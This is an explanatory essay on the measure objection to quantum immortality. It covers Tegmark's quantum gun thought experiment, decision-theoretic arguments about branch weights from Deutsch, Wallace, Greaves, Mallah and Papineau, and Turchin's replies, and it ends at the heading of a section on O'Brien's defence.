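# The measure objection to acting on quantum immortality

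## The quantum gun and the argument that the player always survives

Quantum immortality is the claim that a person should expect to survive every danger, because the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that some future always contains a version of that person who survived. Some people conclude that a risk of death is therefore never a reason to avoid an action. Proponents of the measure objection reject this conclusion. They agree that a survivor exists, but point out that the futures containing the survivor carry only part of the weight the person had beforehand. They hold that this loss should count in a decision just as a risk of death does. The dispute grew out of a thought experiment about a gun, which requires a little quantum mechanics to explain.

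### Branches and their weights

Physicists describe a quantum system by a wave function, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. Take a particle whose spin, when someone measures it along a given axis, comes out either "up" or "down". Before the measurement its wave function can be a superposition, a sum of both possibilities, each multiplied by a number called its amplitude. With equal amplitudes the state is

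(|up⟩ + |down⟩) / √2

A physicist who measures the particle sees one result, never a mixture of the two. The traditional explanation is that measurement makes the wave function collapse, at random, onto one of the possibilities. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed to do without the collapse. If the Schrödinger equation holds for everything, the physicist included, then the state after the measurement is

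(|up⟩ |physicist sees up⟩ + |down⟩ |physicist sees down⟩) / √2

Each term contains a physicist who remembers one definite result, and on Everett's view both terms are equally real. Interaction with the surroundings quickly makes it impossible in practice for the two terms to affect each other, after which they count as separate branches. The physicist Max Tegmark stressed in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997) that Everett did not postulate a moment at which the world splits. There is one wave function throughout, and describing it as branches is a very good approximation.

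The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude, here (1/√2)² = 1/2. According to the Born rule, which experiments strongly support, the probability of a result equals this weight. In a theory with collapse, that is the chance that the result occurs. In many-worlds both results occur, so it is much less clear what the one-half is a probability of. *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), the physicist Lev Vaidman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the rule as a postulate that an observer should set her probability for a result in proportion to the total weight of the branches that contain it. Other physicists and philosophers have tried to derive the rule from principles of rational choice or from symmetry, but critics dispute every derivation. Counting branches cannot replace the rule. If two results have weights of one-third and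 two-thirds, counting one branch for each gives even odds, which experiments would contradict.

A person also has a measure, which is the total weight of all the branches in which that person exists. Nobody can feel their own measure, and Vaidman remarks that objects seem just as heavy and lights just as bright however small it is. In ordinary life it stays constant, because each branching only divides the existing weight among more versions of the person, but it falls when the person dies in some of the branches.

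All of this depends on the many-worlds interpretation, which has serious supporters but is far from a consensus among physicists, by Vaidman's own account.

### Tegmark's gun

Everett published nothing about what his theory might mean for someone in mortal danger. In a biographical sketch, Eugene Shikhovtsev reports an acquaintance's recollection that Everett privately believed the theory guaranteed his immortality; another biographer, Peter Byrne, thinks he probably did not. Mallah (2009) says in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that the argument may have first been published in a 1986 book by the physicist Euan Squires. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the logician Bruno Marchal came to similar ideas soon afterwards. Tegmark's paper, published in a journal in 1998, made the thought experiment famous, and newspaper and magazine articles spread it further.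 The measure objection came from critics such as Vaidman, Mallah and the philosopher David Papineau.

The imaginary device measures the spin of a particle in the equal superposition above. It fires if the result is "down" and only clicks if the result is "up". The player first listens to ten rounds from a safe place and hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics, including many-worlds, predicts this because she is alive to hear either sound. Her life depends on the result in each of the next ten rounds.

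After one round there are two branches of weight 1/2, one in which an onlooker sees a living player and one in which the onlooker sees a dead one. After n rounds the branch with the living player has weight 1/2ⁿ, which for ten rounds is 1/1,024, a little under 0.1%. Wilson (2020) notes in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* that an outsider who looks in after many rounds will almost certainly find the player dead, and Tegmark says the same of the assistant who operates the gun. These figures are the same as for a single world with collapse, in which the player has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten rounds.

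The player's own prospects are where Tegmark sees a difference. If the wave function collapses, she will hear perhaps a click or two and then nothing ever again. If it does not, the state after the first round contains one branch with a player who heard a click and another with no living player at all. Tegmark argues that "exactly one observer" has experiences on both sides of the trigger event, and that she will therefore hear a click with 100% certainty. The same reasoning applies to each later round, so she will hear ten clicks out of ten. In Tegmark's view she may then reject collapse with 99.9% confidence, though she could never persuade anyone else. (Whether survival really is evidence for many-worlds is a separate dispute from whether it makes sense to play.)

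For the argument to work, the gun must fire before the player can wonder which outcome occurred. Tegmark therefore requires the interval between the quantum event and the shot to be much shorter than the time human perception takes, about a hundredth of a second. Tegmark and Vaidman both explain probability in many-worlds with a case in which an experimenter sleeps through a quantum measurement, and an assistant moves her to one of two identical rooms depending on the result. When she wakes, before she opens her eyes, she can sensibly ask which room she is in, and the Born rule gives her the odds. A slow gun would allow the same kind of question. There would be two living versions of the player, neither knowing which of them was about to die, and each ought to put the chance that it was her at one-half. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent defence of the idea, uses a purer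 example, vacuum decay, which is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

Mallah objects to the words "exactly one observer". Suppose the surviving branch, with half the original weight, contains the whole of the original player. Then after a harmless spin measurement, the "up" and "down" branches would each contain a whole player, and anyone who measured a spin would have doubled herself. Mallah considers this absurd and concludes that each branch holds half of the original measure, whether or not the player is alive in the other. This seems right as an account of quantity, but Tegmark can still make the weaker point that the player has experiences in only one of the two branches.

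### Existence, expectation and action

People who discuss the gun often run together three claims:

- Existence: after any number of rounds, some branch contains a living player.
- Expectation: before the game, the player should expect to survive it.
- Action: the player should choose as if her survival were certain.

The existence claim follows from the physics, if many-worlds is true and each round leaves some weight on "up".

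The expectation claim also needs a rule for dividing one's expectations among branches when one is dead in some of them. Its defenders renormalise, which means that they drop the branches in which the player dies and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one. Squires justified this by arguing that nobody can observe her own instant death, so she can observe only survival. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* puts the case more carefully by separating two questions. The first is what the player should expect to happen. Here the Born rule applies unchanged, so half the weight goes to her death. The second is which future she should expect to find herself in, which assumes that she has a future self. Someone who asks what kind of home she could give a child, if she had one, ignores the futures in which she stays childless, and the player may likewise ignore the branches in which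 she is dead.

Papineau, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace all accept many-worlds and reject the expectation claim, although Wallace concedes that he has no conclusive argument against it. Mallah argues that the claim requires a consciousness that follows one track at random and picks only from the tracks that continue, and that many-worlds contains no such thing. Vaidman holds that it makes no sense to ask which of her successors the player will be, since she corresponds to all of them.

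The action claim needs another premise, about what the player cares about. She could agree that she will never experience anything except a click and still refuse to play, because she minds that half of her future will be missing. Even the defence in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* covers only the value that comes from the player's own experiences, and leaves out, for example, her family's grief. The measure objection targets this premise. Its proponents grant the existence claim but reject the action claim, on the ground that the player should care about her futures in proportion to their weight. Mallah and Vaidman also reject the expectation claim, but the objection does not depend on whether they are right about that.

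### From the gun to every danger

Quantum immortality extends the argument from one contrived device to every cause of death. However dangerous a situation is, the person has some tiny probability of surviving it, and so does survive in some branch of small weight. Mallah, who argues against the idea, says that in this sense all threats are quantum threats. *Forever and Again* (Turchin 2018), which defends the idea, defines a person as immortal if every moment of their experience has at least one later moment. Such a person has no last moment and so, from their own point of view, never dies. Turchin acknowledges that this definition relies on a hidden and contested assumption, that the existence of a later moment is enough. A critic may accept that a copy survives somewhere but deny that this is immortality, because the copy is someone else or because its measure is too low.

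When ordinary dangers replace the gun, the surviving weight may be far smaller than one-half. Vaidman warns in his entry that not every situation leads to many worlds of sizeable measure. A slow death also passes through injury and illness, so the person is badly hurt in many of the branches in which they are still alive. For this reason Turchin calls quantum immortality one of the strongest arguments against suicide, and urges any reader who is considering suicide to seek professional help.

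Tegmark argued that the player hears a click every time, but he does not infer immortality from this. In a note on his website, which Mallah quotes, he wrote that if nothing were wrong with the argument for immortality, he ought to find himself "the oldest guy on the planet". He agreed that, if the argument were sound, the fact that he is not would severely discredit Everett's theory.

Mallah turns the remark into a general argument by adding up a person's experience over a whole life, weighting each stretch of time by the person's measure during it. If the person lives forever with undiminished measure, the part after a normal lifespan is infinitely larger than the part within it, so the probability of finding oneself at an ordinary age is zero. Since we do find ourselves at ordinary ages, we should conclude by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, that there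 is no such endless afterlife. A very long but finite afterlife would make an ordinary age only improbable, so the evidence against it is strong but not conclusive.

Mallah allows that some branch may contain a survivor at any age, provided that the measure falls fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's measure is constant up to the age of eighty and halves every year after that. All the years after eighty then add up to about a year and a half of life at full measure, compared with eighty years before, so it is not surprising to be forty. It would be surprising only if one restored the measure to its full value after each death, which is what renormalising does if one takes it to describe how much of the person is left.

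A believer can reply that even an immortal is forty at some point, and that an immortal who reasoned as Mallah does at that age would be wrong. Mallah answers that such cases would make up a share of zero among all the experiences in question, and that a method that fails only in those cases is more reliable than any theory in physics. Here Mallah treats one's present moment as a random draw from all the moments of one's life. This assumption is common in reasoning of this kind, but a believer who rejects it can also reject the argument.

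Tegmark himself avoided this conclusion by arguing that dying is usually gradual. The gun forces an abrupt change from full awareness to none, whereas brain cells fail a few at a time, so he expected to feel less and less self-aware until an anticlimactic end. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004), a popular book by Colin Bruce, reproduces Tegmark's conditions for the thought experiment: the random event must be a quantum one, death must come before the player can learn the event's result, and the player must die rather than be injured. Most accidents and illnesses fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

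Critics from opposite sides have found the same gap in this argument. *You Will Never Die* (2011), a post on the physicist Chad Orzel's blog, points out that a gradual decline consists of many small quantum events, so there should still be a branch in which everyone else's mind fades and one's own stays clear through a run of luck. The post treats this as a reason not to back away from immortality, if one accepts the rest of the argument. Mallah agrees about the clear-headed branch but draws the opposite conclusion. Whether a person fades or dies suddenly in one branch has no effect on a branch where the person is fully conscious. Tegmark can still say that most of the weight lies with the faded versions, so one should expect to fade. But then he is using weight to decide what to expect among the living branches, and he needs a reason to ignore it when the other branch contains no living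 person. Mallah needs no special theory of fading. On his account, people are mortal because the branches in which they are fully conscious have less and less measure over time.

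## A bet on the quantum gun: why lost measure counts against playing

Suppose someone offers the player a prize for one round with Tegmark's gun. Her life as it stands is worth V = 100 to her, the prize would add g = 10, and death is worth d = 0. The branch in which she survives has weight m = 1/2. If she counts each branch in proportion to its weight, playing is worth

m(V + g) + (1 − m)d = 1/2 × 110 + 1/2 × 0 = 55

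Refusing is worth 100, so she should refuse. If she renormalises, the surviving branch counts in full, so playing is worth 110 and she should accept.

If she weights by measure, the prize has to make up for the lost branch, so playing beats refusing only if g is greater than (V − d)(1 − m)/m. For one round that is 100, as much as her life is worth to her. For ten rounds m is 1/1,024, so the prize must exceed 1,023V, or 102,300. These are units of value, not money. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, explains that one reward counts as twice as valuable as another if a 50% chance of the first is as good as the second for certain. Perhaps no sum of money is worth 1,023 times as much as her life on this scale, in which case she should refuse ten rounds however much money is offered. If she renormalises, m drops out, and any prize above zero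 justifies any number of rounds.

### When the two rules disagree

For most choices it makes no difference which rule she uses. Let u be the average value of an option's surviving branches after renormalising. The same option's value weighted by measure is mu + (1 − m)d. If options A and B have the same survival weight m, and death is equally bad under both, their values weighted by measure differ by

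m(u_A − u_B)

Since m is positive, A comes out ahead here exactly when it comes out ahead after renormalising.

Imagine that the player cannot avoid one round but may choose between a prize of 10 and a prize of 20. Weighted by measure the options are worth 55 and 60, and renormalised they are worth 110 and 120, so she should take the larger prize either way. Now suppose that the larger prize requires a second round. Its value weighted by measure falls to 1/4 × 120 = 30, while its renormalised value is still 120. The rules can disagree only because the option has changed her chance of being there to enjoy it. (The condition about death matters too. If one option leaves her family richer when she dies, she may count that when she weights by measure, but it disappears when she renormalises.)

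A harmless bet on a quantum measurement doesn't change the survival weight, so the Born rule's success in such bets is no evidence about which rule to use with the gun. The two rules also disagree about ordinary precautions. Suppose a precaution against an instantly fatal danger raises the survival weight from 98% to 100% but lowers the value of surviving from 100 units to 99. The precaution is worth taking if outcomes are weighted by measure (99 against 98), but not if the weights are renormalised (99 against 100).

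### Why weights should guide choice at all

Since both results occur in many-worlds, the player needs some reason to let the weights guide her choice. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a reason based on decision theory, and Wallace developed it into a formal proof. They claim that anyone who knows the weights, and whose preferences meet certain conditions of rationality, must choose as if the weights were probabilities.

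The proof starts with the case of equal weights. An agent can bet on a spin coming out "up" or "down", with the same prize for either bet. She can then erase the record of the spin, which she doesn't care about, and keep any prize she won. Both bets then leave the same physical state, with a prize in half the weight and no prize in the other half, so she has no reason to prefer either.

For unequal weights, suppose the branch with the prize has weight 2/3 and the branch without it has weight 1/3. Inside the prize branch, the agent makes another harmless measurement with two equally weighted results and keeps the prize either way. There are now three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with a prize. If she does not mind branching in itself, the original bet is worth the same to her as a bet that wins the prize on two of three equally weighted results. Similar steps, combined with a standard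 method for assigning values to rewards, yield the Born rule for all weights.

Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, identifies the crucial premise as equivalence, the principle that an agent should treat events of equal weight as equally likely. He argues that this is defensible only in many-worlds, because in a single world there is a fact about which event will happen, and anyone who knew it would bet on that event regardless of the weights.

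Two conditions in the 2009 proof are relevant to the quantum gun bet. The first is consistency over time, which means that if the agent's future selves will all prefer one continuation to another, she should prefer it now. Wallace defends this by arguing that branching goes on constantly, so an agent in permanent conflict with her successors could not carry out any plan. The second is that her preferences depend only on the physical state an action finally produces, not on the steps that led to it.

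A player who renormalises has trouble satisfying both. Suppose she first makes a harmless spin measurement. If it comes out "down", her life will be worth only 20. If it comes out "up", it will be worth 100, and she may then play the gun for the prize of 10. After "up" she will want to play, because 110 is more than 100. Before the measurement, the plan to play leaves her alive with 110 in weight 1/4 and alive with 20 in weight 1/2, which renormalises to

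1/3 × 110 + 2/3 × 20 = 50

The plan to refuse is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 20 = 60. So she now wants her later self to refuse, but she knows that she will play.

She can remove the conflict by renormalising separately at each branching, so that the survivor of the gun gets the whole weight of "up". The plan to play is then worth 1/2 × 110 + 1/2 × 20 = 65, and she prefers it both before and after the spin measurement. But if a single measurement produced the same final branches, the plan would be worth 50 again. Her decision would therefore depend on whether the branching took one step or two, although Wallace holds that branching is continuous and has no definite steps. A player who weights by measure avoids both the conflict and the dependence on steps. She prefers to refuse before the spin measurement, by 60 to 37.5, and after it, by 100 to 55.

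Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, offers a different account of what branch weights mean to an agent. The agent is not uncertain about anything. She knows she will have a successor in each branch, cares about each as her own future self, and must weigh their interests against each other. In Greaves's example, if the agent signs a form, her "up" successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will get chocolate. Whether to sign depends on how much she cares about each successor. This degree of care is the caring measure, and Greaves holds that a rational agent sets it in proportion to branch weight.

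Greaves doubts that the proof compels anyone to care about branches in proportion to their weight. The most natural alternative is to care equally about every branch, but this fails because branches have no definite number. A slightly different way of dividing up the quantum state can change the count enormously while hardly affecting the total weights. With no plausible alternative left, Greaves would accept caring in proportion to weight as close to a basic principle of rationality.

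Greaves does not discuss bets that can kill the agent. Mallah and others applied the principle to such bets, which takes an extra step. Greaves states the principle in terms of the relative weights of an agent's successors, and the player of the gun has only one successor, who has all the relative weight. Someone who renormalises could therefore accept the principle as it stands. But Greaves also allows a version in which the agent cares about whole branches instead of persons. The measure objection depends on this version, in which the branch where the player dies keeps its half of the player's concern.

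### Mallah's argument from the amount of consciousness

Mallah defends the objection without the Deutsch–Wallace proof. He argued in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) that derivations of this kind fail. He assumes instead that the Born rule holds for some reason or other, so that the amount of a person's consciousness in a branch is proportional to the branch's weight.

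He then distinguishes this amount, the measure, from what he calls effective probability, which is the measure of people who see an outcome divided by the total measure. Before the round, the player's measure is 1. Afterwards, the measure of players who heard a click is 1/2 and the total is also 1/2, so the effective probability of having heard a click is 1, but only because the total has shrunk. In harmless experiments the total stays constant, so measure and effective probability are proportional and people learn to treat them as the same thing. Mallah believes that this habit explains the appeal of quantum suicide. Every survivor heard a click, but their total measure is still half of what the player's was before the round.

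For decisions Mallah proposes a sum of measure times quality of life:

U = Σᵢ Σₚ mᵢₚ qᵢₚ

Here mᵢₚ is the measure of person p in branch i, and qᵢₚ is the value, per unit of measure, that the decider places on that person's quality of life there. If only the player counts, the value of playing is 1/2 × 110 = 55, as before. The sum over persons also includes her family, whose grief lowers the total further. Even if surviving had convinced the player that many-worlds is true, she would have no reason to continue, since each further round would halve her measure again.

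Mallah supports this with a classical comparison. A large enough classical universe contains many planets with exact copies of the player, each holding an ordinary gun that fires in half the cases. If they all play, half of them die, and nobody would call the game safe just because some copies survive. The obvious reply is that each of these copies is a separate person who may die, whereas the quantum player is a single person until the branching. Mallah answers that physical distinctness does not matter. He thinks a person would have nothing to fear from a machine that made them vanish and an exact copy appear elsewhere at the same moment, so the game on the planets must be bad because it leaves fewer copies. This will persuade readers who already think of personal identity in this way. Others can say that the game is terrible because of what happens to each separate person, so the comparison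 assumes the point in dispute.

Mallah also compares a slow death with an instant one. If the shot took several minutes to kill, some players would be unharmed and others would be dying, and everyone would agree that the game had been a mistake. Once the dying is over, the survivors are physically identical to those in the instant version. They have not benefited from the deaths in either case, so Mallah concludes that the instant version ends no better. This shows that consciousness from the lost branch does not pass to the survivors, but not that the two versions are equally bad, because a defender of the game can say that the slow version was a mistake only because of the suffering.

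Mallah's argument depends on what people want, and he concedes that no utility function is correct or incorrect. To find out whether someone values measure, he asks whether they would choose to relive exactly the same moments or would prefer to die. After many discussions with advocates of quantum suicide, he concluded that they do want more measure but do not expect to lose any. That is one critic's impression of his opponents, and a player could still understand the loss and not mind it.

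### Renormalising too early

The philosopher Peter J. Lewis described a similar choice in 2000. You may join Schrödinger's cat for an hour in a box that has a 50% chance of becoming lethal. If you refuse, you risk a punishment that is unpleasant but not fatal. Lewis argued that on the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many-worlds, you should get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed. (He meant this as an objection to the interpretation.)

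Papineau's *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003) traces this advice to a hidden choice of principle. Lewis weighs only the good and bad outcomes that your successors experience. One could instead weigh outcomes whether or not you have a successor to experience them, which gives the same advice as ordinary thinking. Papineau finds no good reason to prefer Lewis's principle.

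One might object that only experiences have value, so a branch without any counts for nothing. Papineau replies that one can care whether a secret garden flourishes after one's death, even if nobody will ever see it. Expected value also depends on comparisons, so an outcome without one's future experiences is still worse than one that contains good ones. If we add 1,000 to the value of every outcome in the bet, death is worth 1,000, but playing is still worth 45 less than refusing. Papineau also points out that if the lack of experiences made death irrelevant to choice, it would do so in a single world too. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* attributes much the same point to Wallace and answers that only many-worlds guarantees the player some later experience.

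Lewis's own explanation was that we need to renormalise the probabilities when only some outcomes leave a successor. Papineau calls this premature. When you decide, the objective probability of survival relative to your branch is 50%. Your successor will later be right to put it at 100%, but the successor is in a more specific branch that you have not yet reached. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that many-worlds contains no objective probabilities, only weights. The point about timing also holds for weights, though, because when you choose, half the weight of what follows lies in a branch where you die.

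Papineau allows an exception if branches exist only where minds observe them, because then no branch would contain your death and there would be nothing to count. But in most versions of many-worlds, the division into branches is physical. He adds that the exception would be little comfort, since if branches did depend on minds, there would be no danger in destroying all sentient life.

Paul Tappenden replied in 2004 that when death is a possible outcome, "personal expectational weights part company with branch measures". He argued that our values have to follow the weights in ordinary cases, but that this gives us no reason to think they must do so when we may die. Mallah answers that expectations are irrelevant, because the player has nothing to be uncertain about before the branching. He suspects that Tappenden was tacitly assuming a constant total of consciousness. That would require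 consciousness in the surviving branch to increase at the moment of a death in another branch, but nothing in one branch physically affects the other.

Mallah is right that there is no such transfer, but Tappenden's point does not depend on one. Both rules lead to the same choices whenever survival is not at stake, so their agreement in those cases is no reason to prefer either. A critic needs a further reason to count the branch with death. Papineau's comparison of outcomes is one, and another is that a player who renormalises has trouble keeping her plans consistent.

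*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports a more intuitive argument from the physicist Sean Carroll's 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*. If you lose a dollar on an even bet, it doesn't console you that another version of you won a million. After the branching you are different people, and one person's gain does not compensate the other for a loss. In the same way, a survivor's existence does not compensate the versions who die. A believer will reply that an instant death leaves nobody to compensate. Carroll's point is also in some tension with the arithmetic of the measure objection, which does allow gains in some branches to outweigh losses in others. With a prize above 100, a player who weights by measure should accept one round, even though she dies in half of her future. Carroll's point works better as a warning against looking only at the winner than as a ban on all such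 bets.

### If the Born rule has no foundation

The Deutsch–Wallace proof does not settle the matter by itself. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that the proof assumes a set of outcomes the agent can rank, while the believer denies that oblivion belongs in that set when only the player's own experiences are at issue. Several of the conditions also refer to the preferences of future selves, and the dead have none. This seems a fair criticism of any attempt to take the answer directly from the theorem. It has less force against the example of a spin measurement followed by the gun, because the selves who disagree about whether to play are all alive. The believer can still reject one of Wallace's conditions without contradiction, though having to do so counts against the believer's position.

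Other critics attack the conditions. Wallace names the philosophers David Albert and Huw Price, who propose rival rules of choice that they consider as defensible as the Born rule. They do not recommend these rules, but use them to argue that many-worlds gives no way to single out the right one. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time, and who uses a quantum coin so that each subject gets a branch. The student cares about the pattern across branches, a preference that Wallace's proof does not allow for. If such preferences are rational, a player might likewise care only that some branch contains a survivor with the prize, whatever the size of that branch.

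Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, go further and argue that the interpretation cannot justify the Born rule at all. They see their argument as identifying the structural problem behind earlier criticisms, including those of the physicist Adrian Kent. In their view, the rule cannot be added as a physical axiom, because the theory's basic axioms describe only a wave function and its evolution. Branches and observers emerge later and only approximately, so the rule would have nothing fundamental to assign probabilities to. Nor can the rule be deduced, because no valid argument derives probabilities from premises that contain none. If the premises include principles of rational choice, they need a reason why anyone should follow those principles. The usual reason is that they make success more likely, which already assumes probability, and in many-worlds there are always agents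 who break every such principle and prosper. The rule cannot be inferred from its past success either, because every possible continuation of the record lies ahead in some branch, and without the rule there is no reason to expect one that fits the past pattern.

Defenders of many-worlds reply that other theories are no better off. Wallace points out that in single-world physics, too, most people simply postulate that our expectations should match the objective chances. Papineau and Greaves think it is a double standard to ask more of many-worlds. Adlam and Barandes respond that a single world could at least be uniform in the way prediction requires, whereas in many-worlds nearly every pattern is certain to occur somewhere. Michael Ridley agrees that recent accounts of probability in many-worlds are vulnerable, but believes they can be repaired by treating worlds as extended in time and appealing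 to our uncertainty about which one we are in.

If Adlam and Barandes are right, there would be no justification for the measure objection's claim that the player loses half of anything that matters, or for valuing the bet at 55 rather than 110. The believer would have the same problem, because renormalising also uses the weights to compare one surviving branch with another. She could not say which of two prizes to prefer if each came in only some of the branches where she lives. She would also lose her grounds for believing that there will be a survivor. The evidence for quantum mechanics consists largely of observed frequencies that match the Born rule, and Adlam and Barandes conclude that an interpretation that cannot account for the rule is not viable.

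If many-worlds is false, the gun simply has a 50% chance of killing her, so the expected value of playing is 55. If she is unsure, let p be her confidence that many-worlds is true and that renormalising is the right way to choose in it. If she averages over the possibilities, playing is worth 110p + 55(1 − p), which exceeds 100 only if p is above 9/11, or about 82%.

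## The sleeping lottery player: how defenders answer the objection

Defenders of quantum immortality have several answers to the measure objection, and Turchin introduces the main one with a lottery. Bob asks his friend Alice to buy him a ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning $1,000, then goes to sleep. If the ticket loses, Alice kills him before he wakes. If a quantum event picks the winning ticket, the winning branches have a total weight of 0.1, and Bob wakes up only in those branches.

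An ordinary ticket of this kind is worth 100 dollars on average. Many-worlds doesn't change that, since one in ten of Bob's copies wins 1,000 dollars and the rest win nothing. But Turchin argues that Bob cannot be one of the copies who no longer exist. If Bob averages only over the copies who wake up, the lottery that kills the losers is worth 1,000 dollars.

These figures leave out the value of Bob's life. Let V be the value to Bob of his life as it stands, and let g be the value the prize would add. Suppose the ticket is free and death has a value of zero.

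| Option | All branches, by weight | Waking branches only |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket | V | V |
| Ordinary ticket | V + 0.1g | V + 0.1g |
| Ticket with the killing | 0.1(V + g) | V + g |

If Bob counts all the branches, the killing makes the ticket worse by 0.9V, however large the prize is. In the bet on the gun, a big enough prize could make up for the lost branch, because playing was the only way to win the prize. Here an ordinary ticket wins in the same branches, so the killing only removes the branches in which Bob would have been alive and no richer. If he counts only the branches in which he wakes, the killing attracts him only because removing those branches raises the average.

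### Two kinds of preference

Turchin thinks the right calculation depends on what the player wants. He imagines a mother who needs the 1,000 dollars to pay for her child's cure. If she plays, the child gets the cure in one-tenth of the future, and in the other nine-tenths has neither the cure nor a mother. She does not want this. Turchin calls values like hers world-caring. He believes most of our evolved values are like this, because evolution favours those who have descendants in the largest share of worlds.

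Other preferences, in his view, require only that at least one world has a certain property. His example is a person who cares only about what he might feel, and who can therefore ignore the worlds where he feels nothing. But that person's preference is of a different kind. If Bob only wants some branch to contain a richer Bob, the ordinary ticket already gives him that. He has a reason to add the killing only if he wants his average waking experience to be as good as possible and does not mind how much of it there is. Few people seem to want that. That preference would also favour painlessly removing a branch in which he is happy but slightly less happy than in the others.

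Turchin links preferences about worlds to causal decision theory and preferences about experiences to evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs the act, whether or not the act causes it. On Turchin's account, evidential decision theory would seem to favour playing, since a player can only experience surviving.

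This looks like a mistake. The two theories disagree when an act is a sign of something that it does not cause. If a gene caused both a taste for olives and a disease, eating olives would be bad news but would do no harm. If Bob plays the lottery, however, he dies in branches with a total weight of 0.9, and playing causes those deaths. Both theories therefore value playing at 0.1(V + g) if he counts all the branches. To reach V + g, Bob has to assume both that he plays and that he wakes up, and when he chooses he does not know that he will wake up. The evidential theory also does not limit value to experiences, since it can be good news that one's children will prosper after one's death. Under either theory, Bob should play if his values already leave out the branches in which he dies, so neither theory gives him a reason to have such values.

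Turchin finds both theories imperfect because they ignore other agents who reason the same way. He turns to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent chooses the policy that does best across all possible histories. Turchin argues that this rules out playing the lottery, because if everyone kept playing, the world would soon be empty and money would be worthless.

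*Quantum Russian Roulette*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a game in which sixteen people stake 50,000 dollars each, a quantum device picks one winner, and the others die painlessly. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a reply to the post, quotes its central claim that each player will experience only waking up 750,000 dollars richer, and calls it mistaken. Weighted by measure, each player's expected money is 1/16 × 800,000 = 50,000 dollars, the same as the stake. One commenter on the original post concluded that the game at best redistributes value among a player's future selves. Another pointed out that if everyone joined such a game, each winner would wake in a civilisation with a sixteenth of its population and would probably be poorer in real terms. This would matter even to a player who cared only about his own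 experiences, but it is not an argument against a single game that nobody copies.

### Thin branches and merging minds

Defenders also question whether people mind losing measure. Branching happens constantly, and each successor has less measure than the person they branched from. If someone lets a quantum die choose between ten equally good jobs, each successor has a tenth of the original measure, just as the waking Bob does, and nobody would call that a loss. Turchin similarly remarks that not being on Mars doesn't make him dead there. If every branch without him counted as a death, he would be dying in millions of ways every second.

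The measure objection concerns the total over all successors, which ordinary branching leaves unchanged. The ten successors with different jobs have a total measure of 10 × 1/10 = 1, while Bob's only successor has 1/10. If each job makes life worth V, choosing one by die is worth V, the same as taking one directly. So a person who weights by measure has no reason to mind ordinary branching. The comparison with Mars also overlooks that Bob would have been alive in the losing branches if he had turned the game down, whereas nothing Turchin did removed him from Mars. The reply does work, however, against someone who cares about only one successor, or only about successors who stay almost exactly the same, because that person would lose nearly everything in an ordinary day.

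A stranger reply is that a person can regain lost measure by forgetting. Turchin imagines two women, both called Alice, whose memories differ only in the colour of their first cup. If both forget the colour, their minds become identical. On the view that any exact copy of a person is that person, each Alice then has twice her earlier measure. If one of them then died, the survivor's measure would only fall back to its original level.

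Each forgotten bit doubles the measure if there are enough near-copies who differ in that bit. Forgetting 1,000 bits multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹), which would exactly offset 1,000 rounds with the quantum gun. Bob would need to forget only four bits, since 16 × 0.1 is more than 1.

Turchin admits that this has an absurd consequence. If people should multiply the value of their future by their measure, they could make themselves enormously better off by spending an evening destroying their own memories. He adds that an AI that calculated value this way might destroy its own memories. He takes this as a reason to distrust the multiplication that the measure objection relies on.

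He also says that the merging seems to work only if the copies are causally separate, as they would be if the universe were so large that near-copies of a person arose by chance in distant regions. It is unclear whether it works for quantum branches. In a preprint of the article, Turchin explains that he means that persons merge, not quantum worlds. Two branches that differ in the colour of a cup normally also differ in countless traces left by that colour, so they don't become one branch when a woman forgets it.

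Even in a very large universe, the calculation does not help Bob. When the two Alices forget, the number of people who count as "Alice" changes but the total amount of experience does not, so Mallah's sum, which includes everyone, would not rise. The absurdity arises only if a person weights by measure and also cares exclusively about exact copies of herself. Even if forgetting did multiply Bob's measure by 16, it would do so whether or not he played, so a forgetful Bob who plays would still have one-tenth the measure of a forgetful Bob who refuses.

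A third reply, from ethics, is that a life should not matter less because its branch has little weight, just as people do not think a life matters less because it is far away. The winner's pleasure is just as vivid to him whatever the branch's weight. Turchin makes a related point in an earlier post, *The Map of Quantum Big World Immortality*, comparing a person to a book, which exists as long as one copy does.

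Proponents of the measure objection can accept that each life matters fully to the person living it. Two people in danger each matter fully, and rescuing both is still better than rescuing one. Likewise, a book still exists after someone burns nine-tenths of the copies, but one can still think the fire was bad. These comparisons do not prove the objection, because branch weight is not a count of people or books. But ignoring weight altogether would be worse for the defender, because almost every act leads to almost every outcome in some branch. Without weights, it would be hard to prefer any act to another, and Bob could not say that a likely prize is better than an unlikely one.

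A reader of Turchin's post replied that we should feel the same about a branch of tiny measure as about an event of tiny probability, since the two are the same thing. Critics want this conclusion, but the physics alone does not establish it, as Adlam and Barandes argue. Turchin thinks that surviving with a measure of 1% could mean something different to a person than having a 1% chance of survival, even if the expected value is the same, just as having $10 differs from having a 1% chance of $1,000.

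### O'Brien's defence

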